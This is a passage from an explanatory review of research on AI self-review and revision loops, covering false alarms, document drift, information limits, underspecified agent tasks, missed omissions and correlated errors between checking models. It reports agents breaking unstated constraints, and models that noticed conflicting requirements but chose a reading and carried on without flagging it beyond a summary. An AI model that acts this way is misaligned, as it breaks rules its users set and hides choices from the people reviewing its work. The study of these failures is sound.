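In the skills experiment, the second revision added more than the first, which should be impossible under the arithmetic above. One of the team's examples suggests why. The agent had to create a file and combine some numbers, and it failed in both trial runs. The first revision added an instruction to create a missing file before writing to it. One run then succeeded, but the other still failed because of a calculation error, which the second revision fixed. The model of repeated passes treats a draft as either right or wrong, but a task with several faults can keep failing until a reviser fixes the last one, so the whole gain can come from the final revision.

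The clearest case of gains from later rounds comes from *GameAnything* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which tested coding agents on games, where many parts can fail. The agents received a film clip, photograph or text and had to build something playable from it inside an existing game. A critic then played the game and reported what was missing or broken, and the agent had another hour to revise. The number of rounds was fixed, and a separate judge model scored the games against a list of requirements that the agents never saw.

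Qwen3.8-Flash started at 35.2 out of 100 and gained only 0.8 points after one round of revision, but 14.8 after three. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash started at 51.4 and gained 1.1 points after one round and 7.6 after three. For both models, stopping after the small first-round gain would have missed most of the improvement.

The experiment's design may explain some of the delay. On 98 of the 125 tasks, the first round lasted only 40 minutes, and the agents didn't have the store of lessons from earlier projects that was available in later rounds. The gains also reflect both the critic's reports and extra working time. When the same agents edited existing content instead of building something new, DeepSeek made most of its gains in the first round. Still, each round brought new evidence from playing the game, which a reviewer rereading an essay doesn't have.

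Gains from later rounds can also be poor value for money. After three rounds, Qwen scored 50.0 at a cost of $1.90 per task, while DeepSeek scored 51.4 on its first attempt for $0.26.

### More reviewing, more false alarms

Even a reviewer that only lists errors can waste the reader's time, and extra rounds make this worse. In *More Rounds, More Noise* (Song, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed 30 pieces of work with planted errors, the same pieces used in Song's study of fresh-session review. After a first review, some reviewers saw questions about the piece, with or without answers from a model playing the author, and then reviewed it again. In another condition, a new session reviewed the piece from scratch. The table gives averages per piece, with first and second rounds combined.

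| Review | Reports | Planted errors found, of 5 | False alarms | Repeats | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round | 9.3 | 2.64 | 5.23 | 1.43 | 0.376 |
| Second round with questions | 15.4 | 2.96 | 9.17 | 3.27 | 0.293 |
| Second round with questions and answers | 15.2 | 3.03 | 8.47 | 3.70 | 0.303 |
| Independent second review | 18.4 | 3.10 | 9.70 | 5.60 | 0.263 |

With questions and answers, the number of reports rose by almost six per piece, but an average of only 0.39 per piece were newly found planted errors. The reader got about eight additional false alarms for each newly found planted error.

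Song attributes this to false-positive pressure (here called false-alarm pressure), in which a request to find more errors pushes a reviewer to invent some once it has found the real ones. In one piece of code, the second round produced seven new reports, of which one was genuine and the rest included matters of style and hypothetical edge cases. But the first round had found only about half of the real errors, leaving more than two per piece. As in the arithmetic above, this reviewer had run out of errors that it could find.

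Pressure also can't explain the worst result in the table, which came from the independent second reviewer. It did not see the first review, so it was under no pressure to find something new. It found mostly the same true errors as the first reviewer but added its own false alarms, more than reviewers that saw the questions and answers did. The simplest explanation is that every review generates false alarms, with or without pressure, and pooling the reports adds them up.

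The scoring exaggerates the decline somewhat because it counts repeated reports as wrong, although a reader can merge them quickly. Without repeats, the share of reports that match a planted error falls from about 34% after one round to 26% with questions and answers and 24% with an independent second review. Any real flaw that Song did not plant also counts as a false alarm. The second round raised the share of planted errors found from 53% to about 61%, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how serious a missed error would be.

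In the pilot, some reviewers who saw the author's answers also added noise by criticising the answers instead of the work. Telling them not to reduced false alarms only from 11.4 to 10.5 per piece.

### Asking for reasons and repairs

Even in a single round, asking a reviewer to explain its verdict and propose a fix can make it reject more correct work. Jin and Chen (2026) reported that models rejected 41.9% of correct programs on average when asked only for a verdict, and 60.7% when also asked for an explanation and a fix. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) repeated the study with six newer models and found a much smaller effect. Those models rejected 10.6% of correct programs when they gave only a verdict, 14.0% when they also explained it, and 16.0% when they explained it and proposed a fix.

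Many of those rejections were right. Farrag checked the programs labeled correct against their written requirements and found dozens with real defects, often in cases the tests didn't cover. In one benchmark, the released test code defined its checks but never ran them. With corrected labels, the false rejection rate was 3.7% when reviewers gave only a verdict and 5.9% when they also gave an explanation and a fix. Asking for the explanation and fix seems to make reviewers harsher, but most of the apparent harshness in this experiment came from faulty labels.

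A false rejection does more damage if someone applies the accompanying fix. Excluding programs later found to be defective, 35 of 121 fixes to correct programs failed the tests or did not run. With a 5.9% rejection rate, applying every fix would break about 1.7% of correct programs (b). The same prompt produced working fixes for about 92% of programs with planted bugs (f). The threshold f/(f + b) is therefore roughly 98%, so applying every fix would help unless more than about 98% of the programs were already correct. The fix rate is probably far lower in ordinary work, because these were short programs with planted bugs.

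Farrag also tested a filter that Jin and Chen had proposed for false rejections. It runs the original program and the proposed fix on the same inputs and withdraws the rejection if the two behave identically, or if the fix fails where the original works. On the Python programs, it reversed 62 of 195 false rejections, but also 11 correct rejections.

### What repeated rewriting does to a document

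Another risk of rewriting is that a model returning a whole new version can change passages that nobody had complained about. The effect of many rounds depends heavily on the task.

In the mildest case, the text almost stops changing. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 polish 50 machine-learning abstracts ten times each, with instructions to preserve every claim and number. With the randomness in the model's output set to zero, the first pass changed about 5.9% of the text and the last about 0.03%. Every abstract reached a version that the model returned unchanged, after 2.6 passes on average. At the ordinary setting, the edits shrank almost as fast but never quite stopped.

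The team describes the end point as a form of the text that the model prefers. A text can reach that form with its mistakes intact, especially when the prompt tells the model to preserve every claim. The changes did seem to improve the style. When Gemini judged three versions of each of ten abstracts, it chose the tenth rewrite every time. It also gave every version full marks for keeping the technical meaning.

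A model judge may give a rewrite full marks for preserving meaning even when the meaning has changed, because it misses small changes more easily when much else has changed as well. In *Same Change, Different Meaning*, Kaliutau (2026) planted one change per text in how certain, frequent or precise something was, such as turning "may reduce" into "reduces". Four judge models saw the same altered sentence either on its own or inside a broader rewrite. They wrongly approved it 23 to 60 percentage points more often inside the rewrite, depending on the judge. Using a short checklist of the text's commitments reduced wrong approvals by 24 to 76 points. These effects went in the same direction for all four judges, but only three of the comparisons met the standards for completeness and control that Kaliutau had set beforehand.

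Small changes can accumulate over a long chain of rewrites. In an experiment from *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), small open models, all much weaker than GPT-5.5, rephrased each of 30 news articles 100 times in a row with the aim of keeping the full meaning. The wording and meaning moved away from the original quickly, while factual accuracy fell more steadily and had not clearly levelled off by the hundredth round. A chain using only Llama drifted least, and one that mixed Llama, Mistral and Gemma drifted most, probably because a single model can settle into its own style, while each model in a mixed chain keeps undoing the previous one's choices.

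#### Damage over many delegated edits

Most people who give a model a document want it to do more than rephrase. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 models on real documents from 52 fields, from accounting ledgers to sheet music. It paired each edit with an instruction to reverse it. For example, a model split a ledger into files by category, and then a new session merged the files back in date order. If both steps were done perfectly, the result would match the original, so the researchers could measure damage by comparing the two, without writing a correct answer for every edit.

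| Model | Score after 2 edits | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

The three best models lost about a quarter of the content on average over 20 edits. When Laban and colleagues extended the test to 100 edits, the damage continued more slowly, and GPT 5.4's final score was below 60.

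Individual documents deteriorated in sudden drops, although the average scores declined gradually. About 80% of the total loss came from the few edit-and-reverse pairs that each lowered a document's score by at least ten points. Gemini 3.1 Pro had such a drop in 38% of its runs and GPT 5.4 in 55%. A user who checks two or three edits may well find no errors and conclude that the rest are safe. Weaker models mostly deleted material, which is fairly easy to notice, while the strongest models tended to keep the material but introduce errors into it.

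Results depended heavily on the type and length of the document. On Python code, 17 of the 19 models preserved everything. After 20 edits, GPT 5.4 scored 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) and 59.9 on documents of 10,000. Removing irrelevant files from the prompt raised that model's final score from 71.5 to 77.8. Giving it basic tools for editing files and running code lowered the score to 68.3, even though the tools might have spared it from copying out whole documents.

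These transformations were more demanding than review passes, so a reviewer that corrects a few sentences should do less harm. The models also date from early 2026, and OpenAI's had risen from 14.7 to 71.5 in 16 months, so current ones probably do better. *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Microsoft Research, 2026), a follow-up clarifying the paper's claims, describes the work as a controlled test of how well models preserve information over long tasks. For review, the risk comes from any pass that regenerates the whole document. A reviewer that lists its proposed changes leaves the rest of the text untouched and gives the user something short to check.

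### When to stop

Most loops stop at a limit that someone chose. Song recommends one round of review, and two revisions worked best for the skills that Peng and colleagues studied, but both numbers come from looking at the results afterwards. The game-building experiment shows how poorly a limit from one task could work for another.

Stopping when a reviewer approves lets the number of rounds vary with the draft, but how well this works depends on the reviewer's standards. When Kim and colleagues replaced their clinical rubric with general instructions about safety, helpfulness and empathy, the share of replies the judge flagged for revision fell from 32.67% to 0.39%. The loop ended almost at once, and the replies were hardly better than those produced without a judge.

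Another option is to stop when the edits become small. Wu, Xu and colleagues count an abstract as settled when two successive passes each change less than 2% of the text and less than 3% of its length. They suggest this as a practical stopping rule but have not tested what it would save or lose in practice. It would at least prevent pointless passes, but a model can stop changing a text while serious errors remain.

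A stricter rule keeps a revision only if it improves the score on a set of examples reserved for testing revisions. SkillOpt, one of the methods that Peng and colleagues compared with their own, works this way. It raised the agent's success rate to 75.3% on the first benchmark and 52.2% on the second, close to the 76.6% and 52.9% achieved with their trained reviser. SkillOpt also differs from the other methods in how it proposes edits, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the rule contributed. The rule also requires a reliable way to score revisions, which most essays and reports lack.

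Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review*, tested a stopping rule for reviewing research papers, a task that has no such score. Their system first rechecks each existing criticism against the paper and keeps, narrows or drops it. It only then searches for problems the review has missed. Finally, it decides whether to stop, continue or defer to a person. It may stop only if no serious criticism remains unresolved, and continues only if it can name something specific to investigate.

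The team fixed the method and its set of candidate rules before trying them on 271 new papers. They chose the rule that stopped the review most often while keeping the risk of a missed major problem below 10%. That rule stopped the review on 142 papers, and further searches and checks found a major omission in 8 of these reviews (5.6%, with an upper confidence bound of 9.9%). The system's overall omission rate was 12.5%, which implies that about 20% of the reviews of the other 129 papers still had a major omission, so the rule did distinguish finished reviews from unfinished ones.

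Rechecking old criticisms also made better use of the computation than searching for new ones. On 15.5% of papers, an existing reviewing system made a major criticism that it should have dropped or narrowed. The figure rose to 17.3% when the system used about three times as many model calls to search further. The new system used about the same number of calls, and its figure was 8.1%. Other language models judged which criticisms were justified, so these rates depend on their judgement.

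When the system lacks the material or expertise it needs, it can defer, for example on a paper that doesn't say how its authors chose their test data.

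## Why do errors from missing information or misunderstanding survive review?

More review or rewriting cannot supply a fact that is in neither the prompt nor the model. When a model misunderstands a request, the missing fact is often what the user meant. Information theory makes this limit precise and also shows which errors the limit does not cover.

### The information limit

Write T for the right answer to a request, and X for everything that a series of passes can draw on: the prompt, any attached files, and whatever the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) hold about the world. Write D for the final answer after any number of passes. Each pass works from X, from earlier drafts that also came from X, and from random choices that have nothing to do with T. The data-processing inequality then applies:

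I(T; D) ≤ I(T; X)

I(T; X) is the mutual information between T and X, or how much X reveals about the right answer. It equals H(T) − H(T | X), where H(T) is the uncertainty about the right answer before seeing X, and H(T | X) is the average uncertainty left for a perfect reasoner who has seen all of X. The unit is the bit, the uncertainty of one fair coin toss. I(T; D) is how much the final answer alone reveals about the right answer. So the final answer can't reveal more about the right answer than the prompt, files and weights did.

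The proof is short. One can count what X and D together reveal about T by starting from X or by starting from D, and both counts must give the same total:

I(T; X) + I(T; D | X) = I(T; D) + I(T; X | D)

The term I(T; D | X) is the information the answer adds about T for someone who already knows X. It is zero because the answer came from X and irrelevant randomness. The last term, I(T; X | D), is what X adds about T for someone who knows only the answer, and it can't be negative. Hence I(T; D) is at most I(T; X). The proof doesn't depend on the number of passes, so the limit is the same for ten passes as for one.

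The weights count as information because they retain some of the evidence about public facts in the training text. A second model has different weights, which enlarges X. But no model's weights contain a user's unstated intention, or a laboratory result that nobody recorded in the file. In those cases, a second model can add at most a better sense of what people usually mean.

A reviewer that sees only the draft has a tighter limit, because the draft and the reviewer's own weights take the place of X.

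### A request with two readings

Suppose a user writes "Translate this contract for our Swiss office". Assume that 60% of such offices need German and 40% need French, and that nothing in the prompt or the model's knowledge narrows this down. Let q be the share of cases in which the process, after all its passes, ends with a German translation. It can't tell the two kinds of office apart, so q is the same for both, and

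chance of the right language = 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

The chance of being right is highest when q is 1, meaning the process always chooses German, and it is then 60%. No amount of review can improve on that, because review doesn't reduce the 0.97 bits of uncertainty about the language. Asking the user one question can remove that uncertainty completely.

Review can also lower accuracy. Suppose every draft is in German, German is right for 60% of them, and a reviewer prompted to be critical switches 20% of the drafts to French. The reviewer can't tell which drafts are wrong, so it switches right and wrong ones equally often, and the fix rate f and the break rate b are both 20%. Accuracy falls from 60% to 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56%. If later passes do the same, accuracy approaches f/(f + b), which is 50% whenever the two rates are equal.

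Review may help when a first draft falls short of the limit, as it can. A generator that picks German at random 60% of the time is right in 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of cases. A reviewer that always chose German would raise this to 60%.

Agreement between models does not show that they filled in missing information correctly. Suppose a translation request doesn't name the target language, and German is the right choice 60% of the time. Five models that all use the likelier language will all approve a German translation, and in 40% of cases they will all be wrong. Errors become more likely when a request leaves out several details. With three independent choices like this one, the best possible chance of getting all of them right is 0.6³, or about 22%.

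This limit applies when the process must commit to one answer. Otherwise, it could deliver both translations, or deliver the German one with a note stating its assumption, so the user can at least see the choice. Review could also correct the error if the example were slightly different. If the contract gave the office's address in Geneva, a careful second reading would show which language to use. If the company's only Swiss office were in Geneva and this were public knowledge, a second model might identify the location even if the first did not.

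### Information and computation

The inequality limits how much a draft can reveal about the truth, but a first draft may fall short of that limit. When the input determines the answer, H(T | X) is zero and a perfect reasoner would always be right. For example, the number 8,051 is all you need to work out whether it is prime. A hasty first draft may get this wrong, but trying one divisor after another in a second pass will show that 8,051 equals 83 × 97. Mathematical proofs are similar, because the conclusion follows from the assumptions. The second draft can reveal more about the truth than the first because the second pass uses X again, not just the first draft.

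This is how self-review could nearly double one model's score on satisfiability puzzles without outside help. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* also reports gains from unaided correction, particularly on multi-step reasoning problems. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) agrees that unaided correction still helps somewhat with explicit, checkable constraints, but finds that almost every new system in the 2026 literature bases its criticism on an outside signal, such as running the code or looking up a source.

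Review can sometimes fix only part of a mistake. Suppose a table headed "January to September" lists a shop's sales by product, with a total of $900,000, and a draft says that annual sales were $900,000. A reviewer can catch the error by comparing the sentence with the heading, and can change it to say that the shop sold $900,000 in nine months. But the reviewer still can't give the annual figure. Scaling up to $1.2 million assumes that the last three months resemble the others, which would be badly wrong for a toy shop.

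If the heading were missing, the same numbers could cover nine months or twelve, and the draft's sentence would fit them. Neither a stronger model nor a tenth pass could then establish that the sentence is wrong. In practice there may be weaker clues, such as a total of $1.2 million for the previous year in another file, which might make a strong reviewer suspicious. So it is not always obvious whether fixing an error requires more thought or more information.

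*Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (Ekekezie, 2026) tested a misunderstanding that more thought can clear up. In one scenario, a medical assistant's instructions require any dose change to name the previous dose, so that the patient can go back to it if side effects occur. The patient took 15 mg until six weeks ago and now takes 20 mg, and the assistant proposes 25 mg. The dose to go back to is therefore 20 mg, but the "Previous Dose" field in the patient's record contains 15 mg.

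Each tested model read a draft and a reviewer's complaint that the draft named the wrong dose, then decided whether the complaint was justified. Ekekezie wrote the drafts and complaints in advance with the help of a Claude model, so that only this decision varied. The score averages the accuracy on justified and unjustified complaints, so guessing would score 0.5 on average. GPT-5.2 scored 0.156 without reasoning and 0.942 at its highest reasoning setting. Gemini 3 Pro scored above 0.94 at every setting tested.

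Without reasoning, GPT-5.2 accepted every unjustified complaint and rejected most of the justified ones. A model does this much worse than guessing only if something consistently misleads it, and here the field's label did. The facts in the prompt stayed the same, so the improvement with reasoning came from computation alone. The study used only 10 base scenarios, and the models gave verdicts without revising anything. Still, it gives a practical reason to write "the dose before this change" instead of "the previous dose" when several models will read the instruction in turn.

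Additional passes may also fail to use available information, especially if each starts with no record of what the others tried. In a very small test in *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (2026), Claude Sonnet had five attempts to repair each of three incomplete programs, with no memory of earlier attempts. It repaired none of the programs and repeatedly returned to the faulty version it had started with.

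### What agents do with incomplete requests

An underspecified task is one whose instructions leave out or blur something the right result depends on. In *AM-BENCH*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how models handle such tasks. They took 48 computer tasks, such as setting file permissions or writing a report from access logs, and made seven versions of each. One version stated everything. The other six made the goal, the context (such as which data source to use) or the constraints (such as which files are off limits) either ambiguous or missing. Five models attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses, the programs that supply a model with context and run its tools, for a total of 20,160 runs.

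For each run, a program checked separately whether the model had completed the task and whether it had obeyed the constraints. The program applied the constraints of the full version even when the model had not seen them. The table shows the percentage of runs that passed.

| Version of the task | Completed | Obeyed the constraints | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything stated | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 |
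| Goal ambiguous | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 |
| Goal missing | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 |
| Context missing | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 |
| Constraints missing | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 |

Averaged over the ambiguous and missing versions, an unclear goal cut completion by 57.2 percentage points. Unclear constraints cut completion by only 2.1 points, but they cut compliance by 73.0. The compliance failures matter more for review, because somebody will probably notice unfinished or irrelevant work when the goal is missing. With a constraint missing, the models finish as often as before, but every finished run breaks a rule. Huang, Li and colleagues did not test reviewers, but a reviewer that reads the same instructions would have no rule to check the work against.

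The zero in the last row is partly due to the study's design. The researchers gave the agents tools that could reach protected data or act outside the rules, which made mistakes easy. In ordinary work, an agent will often follow an unstated rule by luck or common sense. The losses from unclear goals are also somewhat inflated, because an agent that stopped to ask a question got no reply, and its run usually counted as incomplete.

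Huang, Li and colleagues estimated how much answering the agents' questions would have helped. They replaced each run in which an agent asked a question with the same system's results on the fully stated task. When the goal was missing, the share of runs that passed both checks would have risen from 12.5% to 36.6%. When constraints were missing, it would have risen only from 0% to 3.2%, because the agents seldom asked about them. An agent has a reason to stop when it doesn't know which data source to use, but it can carry on with the task without knowing about a prohibition.

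More capable models did not make up for the missing information. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna were the best two of the five models when the task stated everything, but came fourth and fifth on average over the six incomplete versions, though the scoring puts any model that stops to ask at a disadvantage. When the constraints were missing, all five models scored zero.

#### Writing the requirements down

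If missing requirements cause errors, stating those requirements should prevent some of the errors. Onagh and Nayebi (2026) tested this in *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code* with 72 people who had studied requirements engineering, the discipline of working out what a system must do. Each used the free version of ChatGPT-4o to write one of two short Python programs. One program had to suggest meeting times within "typical working hours", which the task did not define.

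A third of the participants prompted the model without a template. Another third first filled in a simple template with the goal, inputs, outputs, acceptance criteria and constraints. The rest filled in a longer one that also covered what must always be true, what the program must never do, how it should handle unusual cases, and how it should choose between equally good results. Onagh and Nayebi then ran 33 hidden tests on each program. On average, programs failed 21.5 tests with no template, 19.7 with the simple one (8.7% fewer) and 11.4 with the longer one (47.2% fewer).

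The basic comparison shows a large, clear difference between the groups. A second analysis, which adjusted for the task, also put failures with the long template at about half, but the margin of error was wide and the result was no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Even with the long template, only one program in 24 passed every test.

The source of the improvement is less clear. The participants never saw the researchers' own list of rules, so they can't have used the long template to tell the model what the researchers privately wanted. The template made them think of rules that a sensible program should follow and give those rules to the model. The experiment didn't test what happens when a model fills in the same template. A model might have thought of some of these rules too, in which case part of the improvement came from extra computation and not from new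 information.

All the participants confirmed before submitting that their programs passed their own tests. Those without a template still overestimated their score on the hidden tests by about 23 percentage points. A program tends to pass tests that are based on the same incomplete understanding of the task. People who had used the long template underestimated their score by 22 points, perhaps because they had just listed what could go wrong.

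### Shared misreadings

Models often settle an ambiguity in the same way, so the mistake is hard to find by comparing them. *FCP* (Shashank, 2026) describes the Formal Context Protocol, which is designed to check programs against the original request. Two models separately translate the request into precise logical rules. Software then checks the program against both sets, and any difference between the two sets becomes a question for the person who made the request.

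One test request was for a gift-card program. A card may hold at most $500, loads of $100 or more earn a $5 bonus, and the program must refuse a load "that would take it over" the limit. Suppose somebody loads $495.01 onto an empty card. Under a literal reading of the request, the program must accept the load because the load alone stays under the limit, even though the bonus then brings the balance to $500.01. Both translating models and all three models that wrote the program instead counted the bonus towards the limit and refused the load.

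The two translations agreed, so the system certified all three programs as meeting a requirement that they violated on the literal reading. Mathematical proofs didn't help, because they showed only that the programs followed the translated rules for call sequences of any length, and those rules contained the misreading.

All five models belonged to the Claude 5.5 family, so their agreement is less surprising than it would be among models from different companies. "Misreading" is also a strong word for a departure from the literal reading that Shashank had chosen as the standard, since many shop owners would probably prefer the models' reading. The case is a good example of the information limit because the models' agreement is evidence about what such phrases usually mean, but only the shop owner can say which reading they want.

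The gift card was one of ten programming requests, each containing a planted conflict between two rules. In nine of the ten, the three models that wrote the programs resolved the conflict the same way, and in eight of those nine, their programs gave identical results throughout the tests. Each program passed all the tests its own model had written, up to 745 of them. Every program had to break one of the two rules, so the violations themselves show little about the models. More importantly, the tests never revealed the violations, because each model wrote its tests to match the choice it had already made.

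In the remaining request, an online shop wanted free shipping on orders of $50 or more and a total that never fell when a customer added an item. A $49.99 basket came to $54.98 with shipping, while a $50.00 basket came to $50.00. No program can satisfy both rules as written, so further passes can only replace one violation with another.

#### Noticing an ambiguity without resolving it

Because of the information limit, a model cannot work out which reading the user meant, but it can still notice that there are two. After the gift-card failure, Shashank added another translating model and told it to adopt the reading of the doubtful phrase that the other models had not chosen. Comparing its rules with theirs showed which requirements depended on that phrase, and the system then certified none of the three violations. However, over all ten requests, the first version of this check also withheld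 12 of 87 correct certificates, and a later version withheld 3.

Older models were poor at telling ambiguous requests from clear ones. In *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) rewrote the instructions for 1,304 small programming tasks so that each allowed more than one reading. For example, removing "duplicate occurrences" from the list 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5 could leave 1, 3, 5 or 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. The six models tested were released between 2023 and January 2025, and their first-attempt success rate fell by 7.2 percentage points on average. The loss is fairly small, probably because the models often guessed the reading the original author intended.

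When the models were asked whether instructions were ambiguous, about half of the instructions they flagged were clear. With equal numbers of clear and ambiguous instructions, a model could get the same proportion by calling every instruction ambiguous. Claude 3.5 called nearly all of them ambiguous.

More recent models do much better on short requests. Shashank gave a Claude 5.5 model 60 programming problems with deliberately ambiguous, inconsistent or incomplete wording, along with 20 of the originals, and told it to ask before writing any code. It asked questions about 56 of the 60 flawed problems and one of the originals. In the ten longer requests, where the task was to write the program, the models' closing summaries mentioned the planted conflict in 25 of 30 cases. The models had usually noticed the problem, but they chose a solution and carried on. Someone who checked only the test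 results, and not the summary, would not find out about that choice.

### Detecting omissions

A reviewer may miss an omission even when it has the complete source. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava et al., 2025) tested 14 models on identifying which lines were missing from a copy of a document when they also had the original. The documents were poems, number sequences and changes to computer code, and each copy lacked about a tenth of the lines. An ordinary file-comparison program could do this task almost perfectly, but the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning switched on, averaged an F1 score of 71.2%. It scored 95.4% on the number sequences but only 30.9% on the code changes, where no model scored above 40.0%.

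Three of the models also did the reverse task, finding lines that the researchers had inserted. All three scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on code. Their scores for finding omissions were 56.9% lower on average. Fu and colleagues suspect that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which these models relate one part of a text to another, because a gap contains no text to attend to. Consistent with this, marking each gap with a placeholder improved performance by 35.7% on average. A reviewer can't add these placeholders without already knowing where the gaps are.

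The website for *AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing* still ranks the 2025 version of Gemini first, so these scores are weak evidence of how well current models would do. But the difference between additions and omissions also appears in newer and more realistic tests.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) studied the notes that AI systems write from recordings of medical consultations. In three earlier human audits, omissions made up 54% to 86% of errors in such notes. The researchers took notes that covered the important facts and either removed one fact or added or altered something. A judge model then scored both versions against the transcript. Across eight judge designs, the faulty note scored lower in 79% to 94% of cases when it contained an addition or alteration, but in only 50% to 63% when a fact was missing, compared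 with the 50% expected from guessing.

Rewording the prompt, holding votes and automatically optimising the instructions changed how readily the judges flagged a problem, much as a tougher prompt does in self-review, but did not make them usefully better at telling incomplete notes from complete ones. Changing the task did help. A model that first listed the facts in the transcript could then look for each one in the note, instead of answering the open question of whether anything was missing.

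One version did all of this in a single model call and detected 36.9% of the notes with omissions, at a false-alarm rate of 6.2%. A version with separate steps detected 24.6%, at a rate of 2.7%. Both versions missed most of these notes, although the transcript contained everything needed to find the omissions. Both also failed when a fact missing from one part of the note appeared in another. For example, a note might cite an examination finding in its conclusions but leave it out of the record of the examination.

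Omissions are even harder to find when the reviewer has no source to check and has to think of the missing item itself. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) tested this on lists of acceptable answers, the kind a marking program uses. When two answers were missing, reviewers found them only 10% to 15% of the time. Even when a list was complete, they proposed about one unnecessary addition, so the low detection rate was not due to reluctance to add answers. On one type of task, a reviewer's detection rate exceeded its false-alarm rate by 28 percentage points for wrongly included answers, but by only 4 points for missing ones. The paper found that more capable models were more willing to add answers but no better at finding the missing ones.

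Some errors don't show in the text because they concern its purpose. In *Two Truths and A Lie?*, Shefa, Salado and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 review 13 requirements for a robotic mechanism on the International Space Station. Three engineers had already agreed on the faults in each requirement. The model received the project description and an account of how the mechanism would operate, and reviewed the whole set in 100 separate runs. In a typical run it found a third of the faults.

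Its performance depended on the type of fault. It typically missed half of the ambiguous requirements, which a reader can often recognise from the wording alone, and 89% of those that misstated the underlying need. It also missed every unnecessary requirement in all 100 runs, though the reported rates imply that the set contained only one. One example is too few to show that models generally can't recognise unnecessary requirements, but it does show that an error can survive repeated review, since even a majority vote over the 100 runs would have missed this one.

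Shefa and colleagues attribute these failures to a lack of engineering judgement. The documents may instead have contained too little information about the project for anyone to judge what it needed. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, because the engineers who set the standard had decades of experience that the prompt did not include.

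## How often do different models make the same mistake?

Different models make the same mistake much more often than they would by chance, even when different companies trained them. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. When two models approve the same claim, you can't tell from the approvals whether both are right or both made the same error. For example, several closely related models misread the gift-card request in the same way. Since 2025, several teams have measured how often unrelated models share mistakes.

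### What a second approval is worth

Suppose two models check the same set of claims, and let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of the false claims that each wrongly accepts. The rate at which both accept the same false claim, or joint false acceptance, is

joint false acceptance = p₁p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1 − p₁))·√(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the error correlation, which is zero when the two models' mistakes overlap only as much as expected by chance. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses this formula to separate the two reasons why checkers fail together: each makes errors, and the errors coincide. The formula follows from the definition of correlation. If a checker scores 1 when it accepts a false claim and 0 when it rejects one, the joint rate is the average product of the two checkers' scores. That average equals the product of the two average scores plus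 the covariance of the scores. The covariance is ρ times the product of the two standard deviations, and a score that is 1 with probability p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)).

If two models wrongly accept 10% and 5% of false claims and their errors are independent, 0.5% of false claims get past both. At ρ = 0.3, the second term adds 0.3 × 0.300 × 0.218, or nearly 2 percentage points, which brings the total to about 2.5%. Since the better model accepts 5% of false claims, the other model catches about half of its errors, compared with 90% if their errors were independent.

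| Error correlation | False claims that both accept | Share of the better model's errors exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 77% |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 3.8% | 25% |
| 0.69 (the maximum) | 5.0% | 0% |

The correlation can't exceed 0.69 in this example because the false claims that both models accept can't outnumber those the better model accepts. Most of the average correlations in the studies below are between 0.25 and 0.5, so the middle rows are the realistic ones.

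Suppose two checkers review 1,000 claims, of which 200 are false, and both accept every true claim. The better checker alone lets through 10 false claims. If both must approve, 1 false claim gets through when their errors are independent, and about 5 when their errors have a correlation (ρ) of 0.3. Requiring the second approval still helps, but someone who assumes independence will expect only a fifth of the errors that remain.

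### Choosing the same wrong answer

The largest study of shared mistakes, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), covers more than 350 models. Most of the data come from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. For every pair of models, the team took the questions both got wrong and counted how often they picked the same wrong option. On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, with 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices among the three wrong options. On a Hugging Face leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

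Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even two strangers would tend to choose the same wrong answer more often than random choice predicts. Comparing different pairs of models is therefore more informative than comparing models with random choice. On Helm, when both models were wrong, pairs from the same company gave the same wrong answer 2.2 percentage points more often than other pairs, after adjusting for accuracy. Accuracy mattered more. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed 13.5 points more often than two average models. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, accuracy mattered less than sharing a company or a base architecture. The same increase in accuracy added 5.0 points, compared with 6.6 for a shared company and 7.6 for a shared base architecture.

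Using models from different companies doesn't guarantee that they will make different mistakes. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, which were about 22% of all the questions. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

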